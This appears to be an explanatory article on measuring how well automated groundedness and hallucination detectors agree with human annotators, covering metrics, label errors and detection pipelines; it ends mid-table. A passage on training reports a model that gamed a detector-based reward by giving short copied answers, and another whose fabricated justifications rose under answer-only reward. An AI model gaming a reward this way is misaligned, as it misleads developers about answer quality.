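# How accurately automated groundedness and hallucination detectors match human annotators

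## What a groundedness detector checks and how its agreement with people is measured

A groundedness detector is a program that compares a text, usually written by a language model, with the source it should be based on and labels the text's statements as supported or unsupported. The source may be a news article, a court opinion, the transcript of a medical consultation or web pages retrieved by a search system. Models that summarise such sources, or answer questions from them, sometimes add information that isn't in the source or garble information that is. These errors are commonly called hallucinations. "Unsupported claim" is a narrower term, because "hallucination" also covers false answers that a model gives from memory, with no source to check them against.

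Suppose the source is this invented notice:

The Millbrook footbridge closed on 3 March after inspectors found rust in two of its cables. The council expects the repairs to take six weeks.

A model writes three claims from it:

- "Inspectors found corrosion on the bridge." The notice supports this, in other words.
- "The repairs should take six months." The notice contradicts this.
- "The bridge opened in 1962." The notice contains nothing on the matter.

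A detector should pass the claim about corrosion and flag the other two. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small detectors and a benchmark for testing them, defines the task as a function M(D, c) that returns 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 otherwise. Claims the document contradicts and claims it doesn't mention both get a 0. If there are several documents, support from any one is enough. Some detectors distinguish between contradicted and unmentioned claims. *VeriFact* (2025), which checks clinical text against a patient's records, labels unmentioned claims "Not Addressed".

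Support also needs a definition. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed testing a claim by putting "According to the source" in front of it and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree. Later work still uses this test. In one of their examples, an encyclopedia entry says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and that his first solo album came out in November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, even though the entry doesn't state his age. The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until someone specifies who he is and when he was that age.

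A detector can be set to allow more or less of this inference. Amazon Web Services sells one with two settings, described in *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. The "Classic" setting lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while the "Standard" setting allows for reasoning. Harrison's age could pass on one setting and fail on the other even if both work correctly.

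### Groundedness, truth and completeness

The "according to" test does not check whether the source is right. The claim that the Millbrook bridge opened in 1962 could be true and still be unsupported by the source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately excluded factual accuracy from the test and left the quality of sources to other measures.

A claim can also be grounded in its source and still be false. BBC podcast co-host Thomas Germain published a blog post naming himself the winner of a hot-dog eating championship that never took place. A day later Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of its search results, repeated the victory as fact. A perfect groundedness detector would pass that claim if given the blog post as its source. The example comes from a New York Times report that also ran in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026).

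The same report has figures for answers that are true but ungrounded. At the newspaper's request, the AI company Oumi put 4,326 factual questions to Google. In February 2026, the overviews had the right answer 91% of the time, but 56% of those right answers came with links that did not fully support them. Oumi reported that 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. Full support was the stricter standard because it applied to every claim in the overview, while correctness concerned only the question asked. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches. Oumi also measured support with its own groundedness detector, whose error rate it estimated from a small hand-checked sample, so the 56% figure depends on that detector's accuracy.

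Groundedness does not require completeness. "A footbridge closed in March" is a grounded summary of the notice even though it leaves out the reason, so a groundedness detector should not flag the omission. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks that ranks language models on factual accuracy, gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told that the company "faced challenges". Because a model could score well with such answers, the benchmark separately disqualifies responses that fail to address the request.

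Detectors sometimes confuse omissions with failures of groundedness. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the UK medicines regulator in which a judge (a language model serving as the detector) made this error when assessing machine-written radiology summaries, while the radiologists treated the two as separate problems.

### Where detectors stand in for people

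Developers use detectors to test systems that retrieve passages and generate answers from them. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), for instance, built a policy assistant for students and had both GPT-5.4 and human raters score its answers for groundedness. Public leaderboards also use detectors. Vectara has language models summarise a fixed set of articles, runs its own detector on the summaries, and counts any score below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a hallucination. AWS's product blocks answers that score below a threshold set by the customer, such as 0.7, before they reach the user. Auditors apply similar tools to finished documents. Fox and colleagues, for example, used AI reviewers to check 565 clinical notes drafted by commercial software.

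A detector can also supply the reward signal in training. According to *MedAgent-R1* (2026), training a medical question-answering model only to get the answer right raised its rate of fabricated justifications from 16.5% to 31.8%. A reward that also required groundedness brought the rate down to 4.7%. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that a detector marked as supported. That share rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the reward did not measure completeness, and the answers became less complete. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, most of them copied from the source, and the model's score for including the right short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

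People could do all of this checking, but there is too much of it and their time is expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an expert oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour. Even ordinary annotators cost far more than a model. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) reports that GPT-4o labelled about 70,000 answers for an estimated $535, or less than a cent each. The same paper gives a rough estimate of $3,000 for human labels on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a hand-annotated benchmark. That part has about 5,900 items, so each label cost around fifty cents.

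Even short texts can require many checks. *MiniCheck* notes that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. This many checks makes a large model expensive to use. In 2024, verifying a response with GPT-4 could easily cost over ten times as much as generating it, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. This expense is a large part of why researchers build small, specialised detectors.

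### Measuring agreement

To test a detector, researchers run it on claims that people have already labelled and count how often the two match. Take 200 claims, of which annotators marked 20 as unsupported. The prevalence of unsupported claims is then 10%. An imaginary detector produces these counts:

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotators: unsupported | 14 | 6 | 20 |
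| Annotators: supported | 18 | 162 | 180 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

This table is a confusion matrix, and most of the usual measures are calculated from it. Raw agreement, also called accuracy, is the share of claims on which the detector and annotators agree, here 176 of 200 (14 plus 162), or 88%. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%, so its miss rate is 30%. Specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes, here 162 of 180, or 90%, so its false-alarm rate is 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 80%.

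Precision is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 14 of 32, about 44%, and it would fall if unsupported claims were rarer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is high only when both are high. For this detector it is 54%.

Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck. The annotators call 10% of the claims unsupported and the detector flags 16%. If the two made their choices independently, they would both say "unsupported" on 0.10 × 0.16 = 1.6% of claims and both say "supported" on 0.90 × 0.84 = 75.6%, which makes 77.2% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

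κ = (0.88 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772) ≈ 0.47

Now replace the detector with one that flags nothing at all.

| Measure | The detector above | Flags nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw agreement | 88% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 0% |
| Specificity | 90% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Precision | 44% | undefined |
| F1 | 54% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0 |

By raw agreement the useless detector wins. This matters in practice because, as *MiniCheck* notes, most generated statements are correct.

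*The FACTS Leaderboard* compares candidate judges with human ratings of 320 whole responses. The published percentages work out to 252 responses that people rated as grounded and 68 that they did not, so a judge that passed everything would have reached 79% raw agreement. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest raw agreement, 80.9%, but caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses. GPT-5 with a revised prompt agreed with the raters only 71.6% of the time but caught 46, and it wrongly flagged 69 grounded responses to Gemini's 3. The paper ranks the candidates by macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each class and so gives the rarer class equal weight, and it uses GPT-5 as one of its two judges.

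Correcting for chance can reduce high raw agreement to a kappa near zero. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared two automated groundedness checks, with no human annotators, on 1,917 runs of AI agents. The checks agreed on 77.6% of the runs, but kappa was 0.09. Both rejected most answers (one accepted 20.9% as grounded, the other 6.4%), and two independent checks with those acceptance rates would agree about 75% of the time.

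Similar averages are even weaker evidence of agreement. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, human raters gave the assistant's answers a mean groundedness of 1.632 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the GPT-5.4 judge gave them 1.667. But weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.40. The judge could estimate the assistant's overall performance well and still be poor at identifying which answers were bad.

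Very different detectors can have the same balanced accuracy, because it averages sensitivity and specificity. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to questions written by experts, and found a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 68%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small specialised detector, had the same balanced accuracy with the two rates nearly reversed. The small detector is the better choice for someone worried about missed errors, but balanced accuracy alone doesn't show this.

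Most detectors produce a score, and the user sets the threshold for flagging a claim. Each threshold gives a different sensitivity and false-alarm rate. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against false-alarm rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random unsupported claim as more suspect than a random supported one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, a detector with a good AUROC can still miss many unsupported claims at the threshold in use.

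The measures above treat "unsupported" as the positive class, the one the detector is looking for, but many papers treat "supported" as positive, so the same term can refer to different measures. Godbole and Jia count "attributable" as positive, so their "true negative rate" is what this section calls sensitivity, and the ExpertQA figures above are converted accordingly. In the FACTS comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro's "recall" of 98.8% is specificity in this section's terms, so it doesn't measure how much unsupported text the judge catches. F1 also depends on which class is positive. The imaginary detector's F1 rises from 54% to 93% when "supported" is the positive class, even though its verdicts stay the same.

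### What agreement with annotators leaves open

All these measures treat the annotators' labels as correct, so they depend on how reliable those labels are. In the *VeriFact* study, the detector matched the clinicians' reference labels on 88.8% of claims, and individual clinicians matched one another on 88.5%. Since the clinicians themselves disagreed this often, some of the detector's apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels.

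A detector's error rates on a benchmark may not hold in a new domain, such as clinical notes or legal drafts. Godbole and Jia compared five detectors across 14 datasets and found that performance did not carry over reliably. They advise checking a detector against human labels in the domain of interest before relying on it.

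## How reliable the human labels are

Whoever builds a benchmark decides who rates the texts, how many people rate each one, and how to combine their opinions into one label. These decisions affect the labels, and therefore how accurate a detector appears to be.

### From ratings to a label

Some benchmarks hire experts, and others use crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, used both. Three experts and five crowd workers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for consistency with its article. For QAGS-C, a set of 235 news summaries, three raters answered yes or no for every sentence. A later project called TRUE reduced both sets to one label per summary, using rules described in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). A SummEval summary counts as supported only if all three experts gave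 it a 5. A QAGS-C summary passes if every sentence got a yes from at least two of its three raters.

If one of three raters objects to one sentence of a summary, the summary counts as unsupported under the SummEval rule but supported under the QAGS-C rule. A QAGS-C summary can count as supported even when all three raters found fault with it, as long as each objected to a different sentence.

Some invented error rates show what is at stake. Let each rater miss 30% of real errors and object to 5% of sound texts, independently of the others:

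| | One rater | Majority of three | Any one of three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real errors missed | 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| Sound texts labelled unsupported | 5% | 0.7% | 14.3% |

The strict rule catches nearly every error, but when errors are rare, most of its "unsupported" labels can be wrong. Among 1,000 texts of which 100 contain an error, it labels 97 of the bad texts and 128 of the sound ones as unsupported. The majority rule mislabels only about 6 sound texts, but it misses 22 of the 100 bad ones. Real raters tend to make mistakes on the same passages, so adding raters helps less than it does in this example.

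Under TRUE's labels, 18.4% of summaries in SummEval and 51.9% in QAGS-C are unsupported. The datasets contain different summaries, so their different labeling rules can't explain the whole gap. But the rules do change what a detector's sensitivity measures. On SummEval, it is how often the detector catches summaries that at least one expert marked down, and on QAGS-C, it is how often the detector catches summaries with a sentence that most raters rejected.

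### Wrong labels and arguable ones

Whatever the labeling rule, raters sometimes make mistakes, and some claims have no single right label. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to separate these two problems using 14 public datasets: the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that require combining several facts) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex material).

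The researchers began by discarding claims that nobody could check. A language model read each claim without its source and rejected those that were too vague or purely a matter of opinion, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", which doesn't identify the employees or the offer. This removed about 42% of the examples. In a trial on 100 examples from each dataset, the filter rejected 6 from Reveal and 85 from RAGTruth. A second filter removed another 3%, which copied the source so closely that checking them was trivial. After balancing the two labels and removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,749 examples.

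Seo and colleagues used models to find suspicious human labels because reading every example would have taken too long. Four models each produced a label and reasoning for every example, and on 40% of the examples at least one model's label differed from the human label. A smaller model then checked whether the reasoning covered the whole claim, whether it led to the stated verdict and whether each step was sound. The reasoning passed all three checks on 344 examples.

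Five of the paper's authors read those 344 examples, two people to each, at about four minutes per example. Each reader judged whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any of it was debatable. They counted the original label as wrong if both readers found the reasoning correct and not debatable, and the model as wrong if both found it incorrect and not debatable. They treated the rest as ambiguous. The two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples in the first round. After rereading the disputed examples to correct their own mistakes, they counted 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 model errors.

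The 52.4% agreement in Seo and colleagues' study is not directly comparable with the 88.5% among the clinicians in *VeriFact*. Seo and colleagues' readers saw only examples where a model had given a plausible argument against the human label, whereas the clinicians labelled ordinary claims.

The wrong and ambiguous examples together make up about 16% of the 1,749. Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the original datasets, and it could be too high or too low for them. Their first filter had already removed many vague claims, which lowers the figure. They also left 1,405 examples unread, which still include any label errors that the models didn't convincingly dispute.

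They sorted the ambiguous examples by the main cause of the doubt:

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | An article discusses a photographer it calls "Richardson". The claim is about Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company says of an offensive tweet, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." The claim is that it apologised. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | A table of a language's consonants contains a phonetic symbol. The claim is that the language has the Spanish ñ, which is the sound that symbol stands for. |
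| Numerical | 10.1% | The source gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds. The claim says "around 198". |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these kinds. Some of the examples seem less ambiguous than others, since few people would object to "around 198". The betting company example is harder because an ordinary reader could either accept or reject the statement "according to the source, the company apologised", and two raters who disagree about it may both have read the source carefully. Adding raters would show how opinion divides, but it wouldn't reveal a fact that settles the question. A benchmark's instructions can set a rule for such cases, but the rule may differ between benchmarks.

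### How corrected labels change a ranking

Seo and colleagues then scored nine detectors twice, once on the original examples and once with the wrong labels corrected and the ambiguous examples removed. They left out the four models that had found the suspicious labels. These are the macro-F1 scores of the five that led on the original labels:

| Detector | Original labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank |
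|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

A small specialised detector beats o1, a much larger reasoning model, on the original labels but trails it by four points on the corrected ones. Based on the original results, a buyer could reasonably choose the small detector to save money, but might not after seeing the corrected results.

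The second ranking may not be the true one. An example could only be corrected or removed if a large general-purpose model had contradicted its label, so the procedure favours detectors whose judgements resemble those models'. On the 159 ambiguous examples, measured against their original labels, o1 scored 9.4, far worse than guessing. This is probably because the examples were selected through disagreements between their labels and models similar to o1. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the datasets treat ambiguous cases differently, but inconsistent labels should pull a detector's score towards chance, not far below it. MiniCheck, a different sort of system, scored 30.9, the highest of the nine, so removing the examples was bound to help o1 more than MiniCheck. The experiment does show that a modest share of doubtful labels is enough to reorder detectors whose scores are within a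 few points of one another.

### When adjudicators side with the models

Atasoy and colleagues used a similar method to test whether benchmarks make language models look worse at detection than they are. They ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SummEval and QAGS-C, requiring each model to explain its verdict and quote an unsupported passage or answer "none". The human label and the two models' verdicts were not unanimous for 41 QAGS-C summaries and 242 SummEval summaries. Two adjudicators relabelled all 41 QAGS-C summaries and the first 100 SummEval summaries, first separately and then by discussing their differences.

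The published percentages work out to the following counts for cases where both models contradicted the original label:

| Adjudicators sided with the models | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Models found an unsupported passage, label said supported | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Models found nothing, label said unsupported | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| All such cases | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

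When Gemini was the only model that dissented, the adjudicators agreed with it in about three-quarters of cases on each benchmark. When GPT-5 Mini was the only one, they agreed with it in just 1 of 12 cases on QAGS-C and 3 of 10 on SummEval.

With the new labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 86.0% to 90.2%, and Gemini's from 87.7% to 96.2%. The paper also estimates gains of 2.3 and 3.8 points on SummEval, assuming that the 142 unreviewed conflicts would have turned out like the first 100. These estimates are less reliable than the QAGS-C results because they contradict the paper's other figures. After the review, the label and both models agree on about 92.4% of SummEval summaries, so each model's accuracy must be at least that high, but the paper reports about 91% for both.

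Even those don't show that the models were right as often as the adjudicators said. The adjudicators, two of the paper's authors, saw each model's reasons and quoted passage, but only a bare label from the original raters. Their choices could mean that models find errors people overlook, or that a confident explanation is persuasive when it picks out the offending words. To tell these apart, the study would have needed adjudicators who saw only the article and the summary, or who saw an equally good argument for each verdict.

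The tie-breaking procedure also favored the models. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after discussion, the final label was decided by a majority of five votes, one each from the two adjudicators, the two models and the original label. When both models disagreed with the original label, one adjudicator's vote was therefore enough to overturn it.

Nobody reviewed the 194 QAGS-C summaries on which the label and both models agreed, either. Some of those labels may also be wrong, and correcting them would have lowered both models' scores. The accuracy gains therefore come from a review that looked for mistakes only where correcting them was likely to raise the scores. Still, the adjudicators overturned 22 of the 235 QAGS-C labels, about 9%, and persuasion is unlikely to account for all of them.

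### Labels for whole summaries

A summary usually counts as unsupported if even one of its sentences is unsupported. Raters who give the whole summary a single label are therefore supposed to check every sentence, but they may go by their overall impression instead. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether the labels reflect sentence-by-sentence checking or an overall impression.

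Researchers had five small and mid-sized open-weight judge models label each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks as supported (1) or unsupported (0). They then combined each summary's sentence labels by taking the minimum, which applies the strict definition, and by taking the mean, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one error gets a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The researchers measured how strongly each score correlated with the benchmark's single label for the summary. If raters follow the strict definition, the minimum should correlate more strongly than the mean.

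An imperfect judge could distort this test, because a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0. DiverSumm's summaries average 8.5 sentences. A judge that wrongly flagged 10% of supported sentences would flag at least one in about 59% of flawless summaries of that length, while the mean would barely change. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the error rate above which a judge's mistakes alone might make the mean fit better. The limit was 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% on AggreFact-Other, and on the other two benchmarks the test holds for any judge better than chance. They then had an annotator label 492 sentences without seeing the judges' answers. All five judges had error rates below the limits, though this check covered only 25 summaries per benchmark.

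They also looked for individual mistakes in the labels. They took up to 25 summaries per benchmark that were labelled as supported but in which every judge had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator then checked sentences that all five judges had flagged.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fits better | Correlation for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge (minimum / mean) | "Supported" summaries that all five judges dispute | Flagged sentences the annotator found unsupported |
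|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 0.39 / 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Zhang and colleagues call the pattern averaging bias. The evidence for it is good on two of the benchmarks and weak on the others. A simulation in the paper shows that the correlations on AggreFact-CNN would differ by only 0.03 even if 60% of the labels came from averaging. The researchers rightly conclude that a small gap doesn't rule out bias, but it is also poor evidence of bias.

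HaluEval gives the clearest numbers because it has 20,000 summaries, but its wrong labels may have another cause. It includes reference summaries from a news dataset that are known to contain scraps of web-page text, such as navigation links. A benchmark built on the assumption that its reference summaries are sound will contain mistakes of this kind even if no rater averaged anything. AggreFact-Other is therefore the most informative case. If the annotator's findings there hold across the dataset, about three in ten of its "supported" summaries contain an unsupported sentence.

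The same thing seems to happen within sentences. Zhang and colleagues split sentences into smaller claims on two other datasets with human labels for each sentence, and the mean of the claim scores again fitted the labels better than the minimum for every judge. These benchmarks will therefore count real errors as false alarms when a detector checks each claim separately, while a more lenient detector that forms an overall impression, as the raters may have done, will appear more accurate.

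### Which way the labels err

These audits found mistakes in different directions. Averaging bias leads raters to miss errors, and most of Atasoy and colleagues' corrections were of this kind. Of the 22 labels they changed on QAGS-C, 16 went from supported to unsupported. But in Seo and colleagues' audit, the number of "unsupported" labels fell so far that more than half of the 117 corrections must have gone from unsupported to supported. In their sample of AggreFact-CNN, which, like QAGS-C, consists of news summaries, the number fell from 47 to 21.

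The most likely reason is that each audit found the kind of mistake it was set up to find. Zhang and colleagues looked for individual errors only among summaries already labelled as supported, so they could only find missed errors. Atasoy and colleagues told their models to look for hallucinations. In Seo and colleagues' search, the four models answered "supported" on more than 80% of the examples that turned out to be ambiguous, so they mainly challenged "unsupported" labels. None of these studies can show how often raters miss an error, because none of them started from texts whose errors were known.

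### What reviewers catch when the errors are known

In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patient messages. The PcMED Project summarises the study in *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 messages with drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors before the replies were "sent".

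On average, the 20 physicians missed 66.6% of the four faulty drafts. Only one physician dealt with all four, and at least 13 missed each draft, so a single unusually hard draft doesn't explain the average. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

These physicians were answering patients as they would on a working day and had not been asked to audit anything, so a paid annotator told to look for unsupported claims should do better. Four drafts is also a very small sample, and some of the errors were omissions rather than failures of groundedness. Including omissions may matter less than it seems, since *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught them about as often as objective errors.

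With a miss rate this high, a majority vote catches fewer errors than a single reader. If three readers each catch a third of the errors independently, at least two of them will catch a given error only 26% of the time. Counting an objection from any of the three would catch 70% of the errors. A majority vote catches more errors than a single reader only when each reader catches more than half of them.

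How often people catch an error also depends on its type. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department in which an open-weight model drafted discharge documents and clinicians edited them before signing. The errors were the model's own rather than planted. The clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. They edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they were not simply signing the documents without review. The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the physicians' final records as seriously consequential.

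The numbers are small, but a gap between 82% and 27% is unlikely to be due to chance. A clinician who knows the patient may notice an invented statement immediately because nothing in the record supports it. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it has a source in the record and reads like ordinary medical prose, so the reader has to stop and ask what the letters stood for. If annotators share this weakness, benchmark labels will be more trustworthy for inventions than for subtle distortions, and a detector that is good at catching distortions will score little better for it.

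Clinicians also leave errors in notes they write themselves. Fox and colleagues audited clinician-written reference notes from two public collections and found material discrepancies with the transcript in every note.

### The ceiling on agreement

If the labels contain errors, even a perfect detector will disagree with some of them. Take 1,000 claims, of which 100 are truly unsupported, and annotators who miss 30 of those and wrongly mark 18 of the 900 supported claims. They label 88 claims as unsupported, 70 of them correctly. Now score a detector that never makes a mistake:

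| Measure | True value | Measured against the annotators |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 3% |
| Precision | 100% | 70% |
| Raw agreement | 100% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | 0.72 |

Scored against the human labels, the perfect detector appears to miss a fifth of the errors, and nearly a third of its flags appear to be wrong. Another detector could score higher only by copying the annotators' mistakes. One that reproduced all their labels would show a sensitivity of 100%, although its true sensitivity would be 70%, and it would beat the perfect detector on every measure in the table. This matters in practice because developers train some detectors on human labels, and those detectors can learn to miss the same errors that the annotators miss.

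A detector can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other, although people often treat agreement between two raters as the ceiling and conclude that a detector which reaches it is as good as a person. Suppose two raters each label 94% of claims correctly in a two-label task and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other about 89% of the time, because a mistake by only one of them makes their labels differ. A perfect detector would agree with each rater 94% of the time, and more often still with a label that several raters had settled together. The detector in *VeriFact* did about as well as the clinicians, but it may still have had several percentage points left to gain.

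How high a detector can score also depends on which claims a benchmark contains. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict 85.3% of the time on the examples that Seo and colleagues kept as clear, and 69.2% of the time on the ambiguous ones. A benchmark with many ambiguous claims will therefore lower the scores of good detectors, even if its annotators were careful.

When a detector disagrees with a human label, the detector can be wrong, the annotators can be wrong, or the claim can be one on which reasonable readers differ. Only someone who checks the source can tell which. Researchers who check usually reread only the disagreements, as Seo and Atasoy and their colleagues did. Errors that both the detector and the annotators missed are among the agreements, so finding them requires people to reread a random sample of the agreements too, without seeing either verdict.

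## How a detector reaches a verdict, step by step

A full detection pipeline splits the generated text into claims and makes each claim understandable on its own. It then finds the part of the source to check each claim against, scores the claim, turns the score into a verdict, and combines the verdicts. Some detectors skip steps. A mistake at any step can produce a wrong label.

Suppose the notice about the Millbrook footbridge is now the first page of a long council report. Page 2 states that the council has hired Hallam Engineering to replace the cables. Page 9 mentions that Hallam Engineering repaired the Dunmore viaduct in 2019. A chatbot with access to the report gives this answer to a question about the bridge:

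"The Millbrook footbridge closed in March after inspectors found rust in two of its cables. It should reopen in about six months. The firm repairing it also repaired the Dunmore viaduct."

The report contradicts the sentence about reopening, because the council expects the repairs to take six weeks. It supports the other two.

### Splitting the text into claims

A splitter divides the answer into a list of claims. Some splitters cut only at sentence boundaries. Others use a language model to break each sentence into single facts. For example, "The Millbrook footbridge closed in March after inspectors found rust in two of its cables" becomes "The Millbrook footbridge closed in March" and "Inspectors found rust in two of the footbridge's cables". This lets the detector flag a particular fact, but it drops the word "after", which connected the two facts. If a flood had closed the bridge and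 the inspectors had found the rust a week later, both claims would pass, and the detector would miss the error in the original sentence.

There is no natural place to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in two states can be reduced to claims as empty as "California exists". They used GPT-4o to run four splitting methods, including their own, Claimify, on a collection of answers from Microsoft's Copilot:

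| Method | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

When an extracted claim doesn't follow from the text, the detector checks something the text never stated. Dropped details are worse for an auditor because no later step can flag them, and VeriScore dropped 44% of the checkable details. Claimify also discards a whole sentence if it contains an ambiguity that the context can't settle, even when the rest is clear. An auditor should count such sentences as unchecked, not as supported.

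Claims can also be too coarse or too fine. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that multi-part claims often passed when the evidence supported only one part, while *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that aggressive splitting removes context. Splitting seems to help mainly when each smaller claim comes with its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), pairing claims with evidence this way raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points on one dataset. Repeating the same evidence for every claim brought no clear gain on that dataset and lowered balanced accuracy by 5.2 points on another.

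With a fixed source, splitting sentences into facts may not improve accuracy enough to justify the expense. When *MiniCheck* split sentences this way, GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, while the cost of running the benchmark rose from $107 to $212. Splitting still shows a reader which part of a long sentence is wrong.

### Making each claim stand alone

A rewriting step, called decontextualisation, uses the sentences around a claim to replace words such as "it" with what they refer to. For example, "It should reopen in about six months" becomes "The Millbrook footbridge should reopen in about six months". If the rewriter picks the wrong referent, the detector checks a claim that the text didn't make.

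A claim can lack context even when it has no unclear pronoun. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if it comes from a podcast on electric vehicles, a search might find him opposing regulation of something else. Metropolitansky and Larson, who give this example, wrote a fuller version of each claim that lacked context and checked both versions against web search results. The verdict changed for 11.5% to 13.5% of all claims, depending on the splitting method and the search engine. Some of these changes must come from the search, since a fuller claim brings up different pages.

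Rewriting claims to replace words like "it" matters less when the source is fixed. If the whole source is about one bridge, for example, a model can usually guess what "it" means. In *MiniCheck*, rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but didn't change GPT-4's average accuracy.

A rewriter can also add unnecessary detail. If it replaces the pronoun "it" with "the Millbrook footbridge, which Hallam Engineering is repairing", the claim contains an extra fact, and readers can't tell which fact failed when the detector flags the claim. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found such needless additions in 1.7% of claims from one rewriting method and 9.6% from a simpler one.

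### Cutting up the source

Many small detectors can read only a few hundred words at a time. The source can be cut off at a fixed length, but then anything the text took from the rest looks unsupported. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) initially gave their detector only 800 characters of each document, though the median length was 3,458. The detector did better when it scored the whole document in pieces.

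AlignScore, a widely used detector, works in pieces too. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it, AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or parts of words), scores each sentence of the text against every chunk and keeps the highest score:

score(claim) = the maximum of s(chunk, claim) over all chunks

*Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) uses overlapping chunks that end at sentence boundaries, so a fact near a cut is less likely to be separated from its context.

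The rule works when all the evidence for a claim is in one place. These invented scores show what happens when it isn't:

| Claim | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 9 | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inspectors found rust in two of the footbridge's cables. | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| The Millbrook footbridge should reopen in about six months. | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The firm repairing the Millbrook footbridge also repaired the Dunmore viaduct. | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

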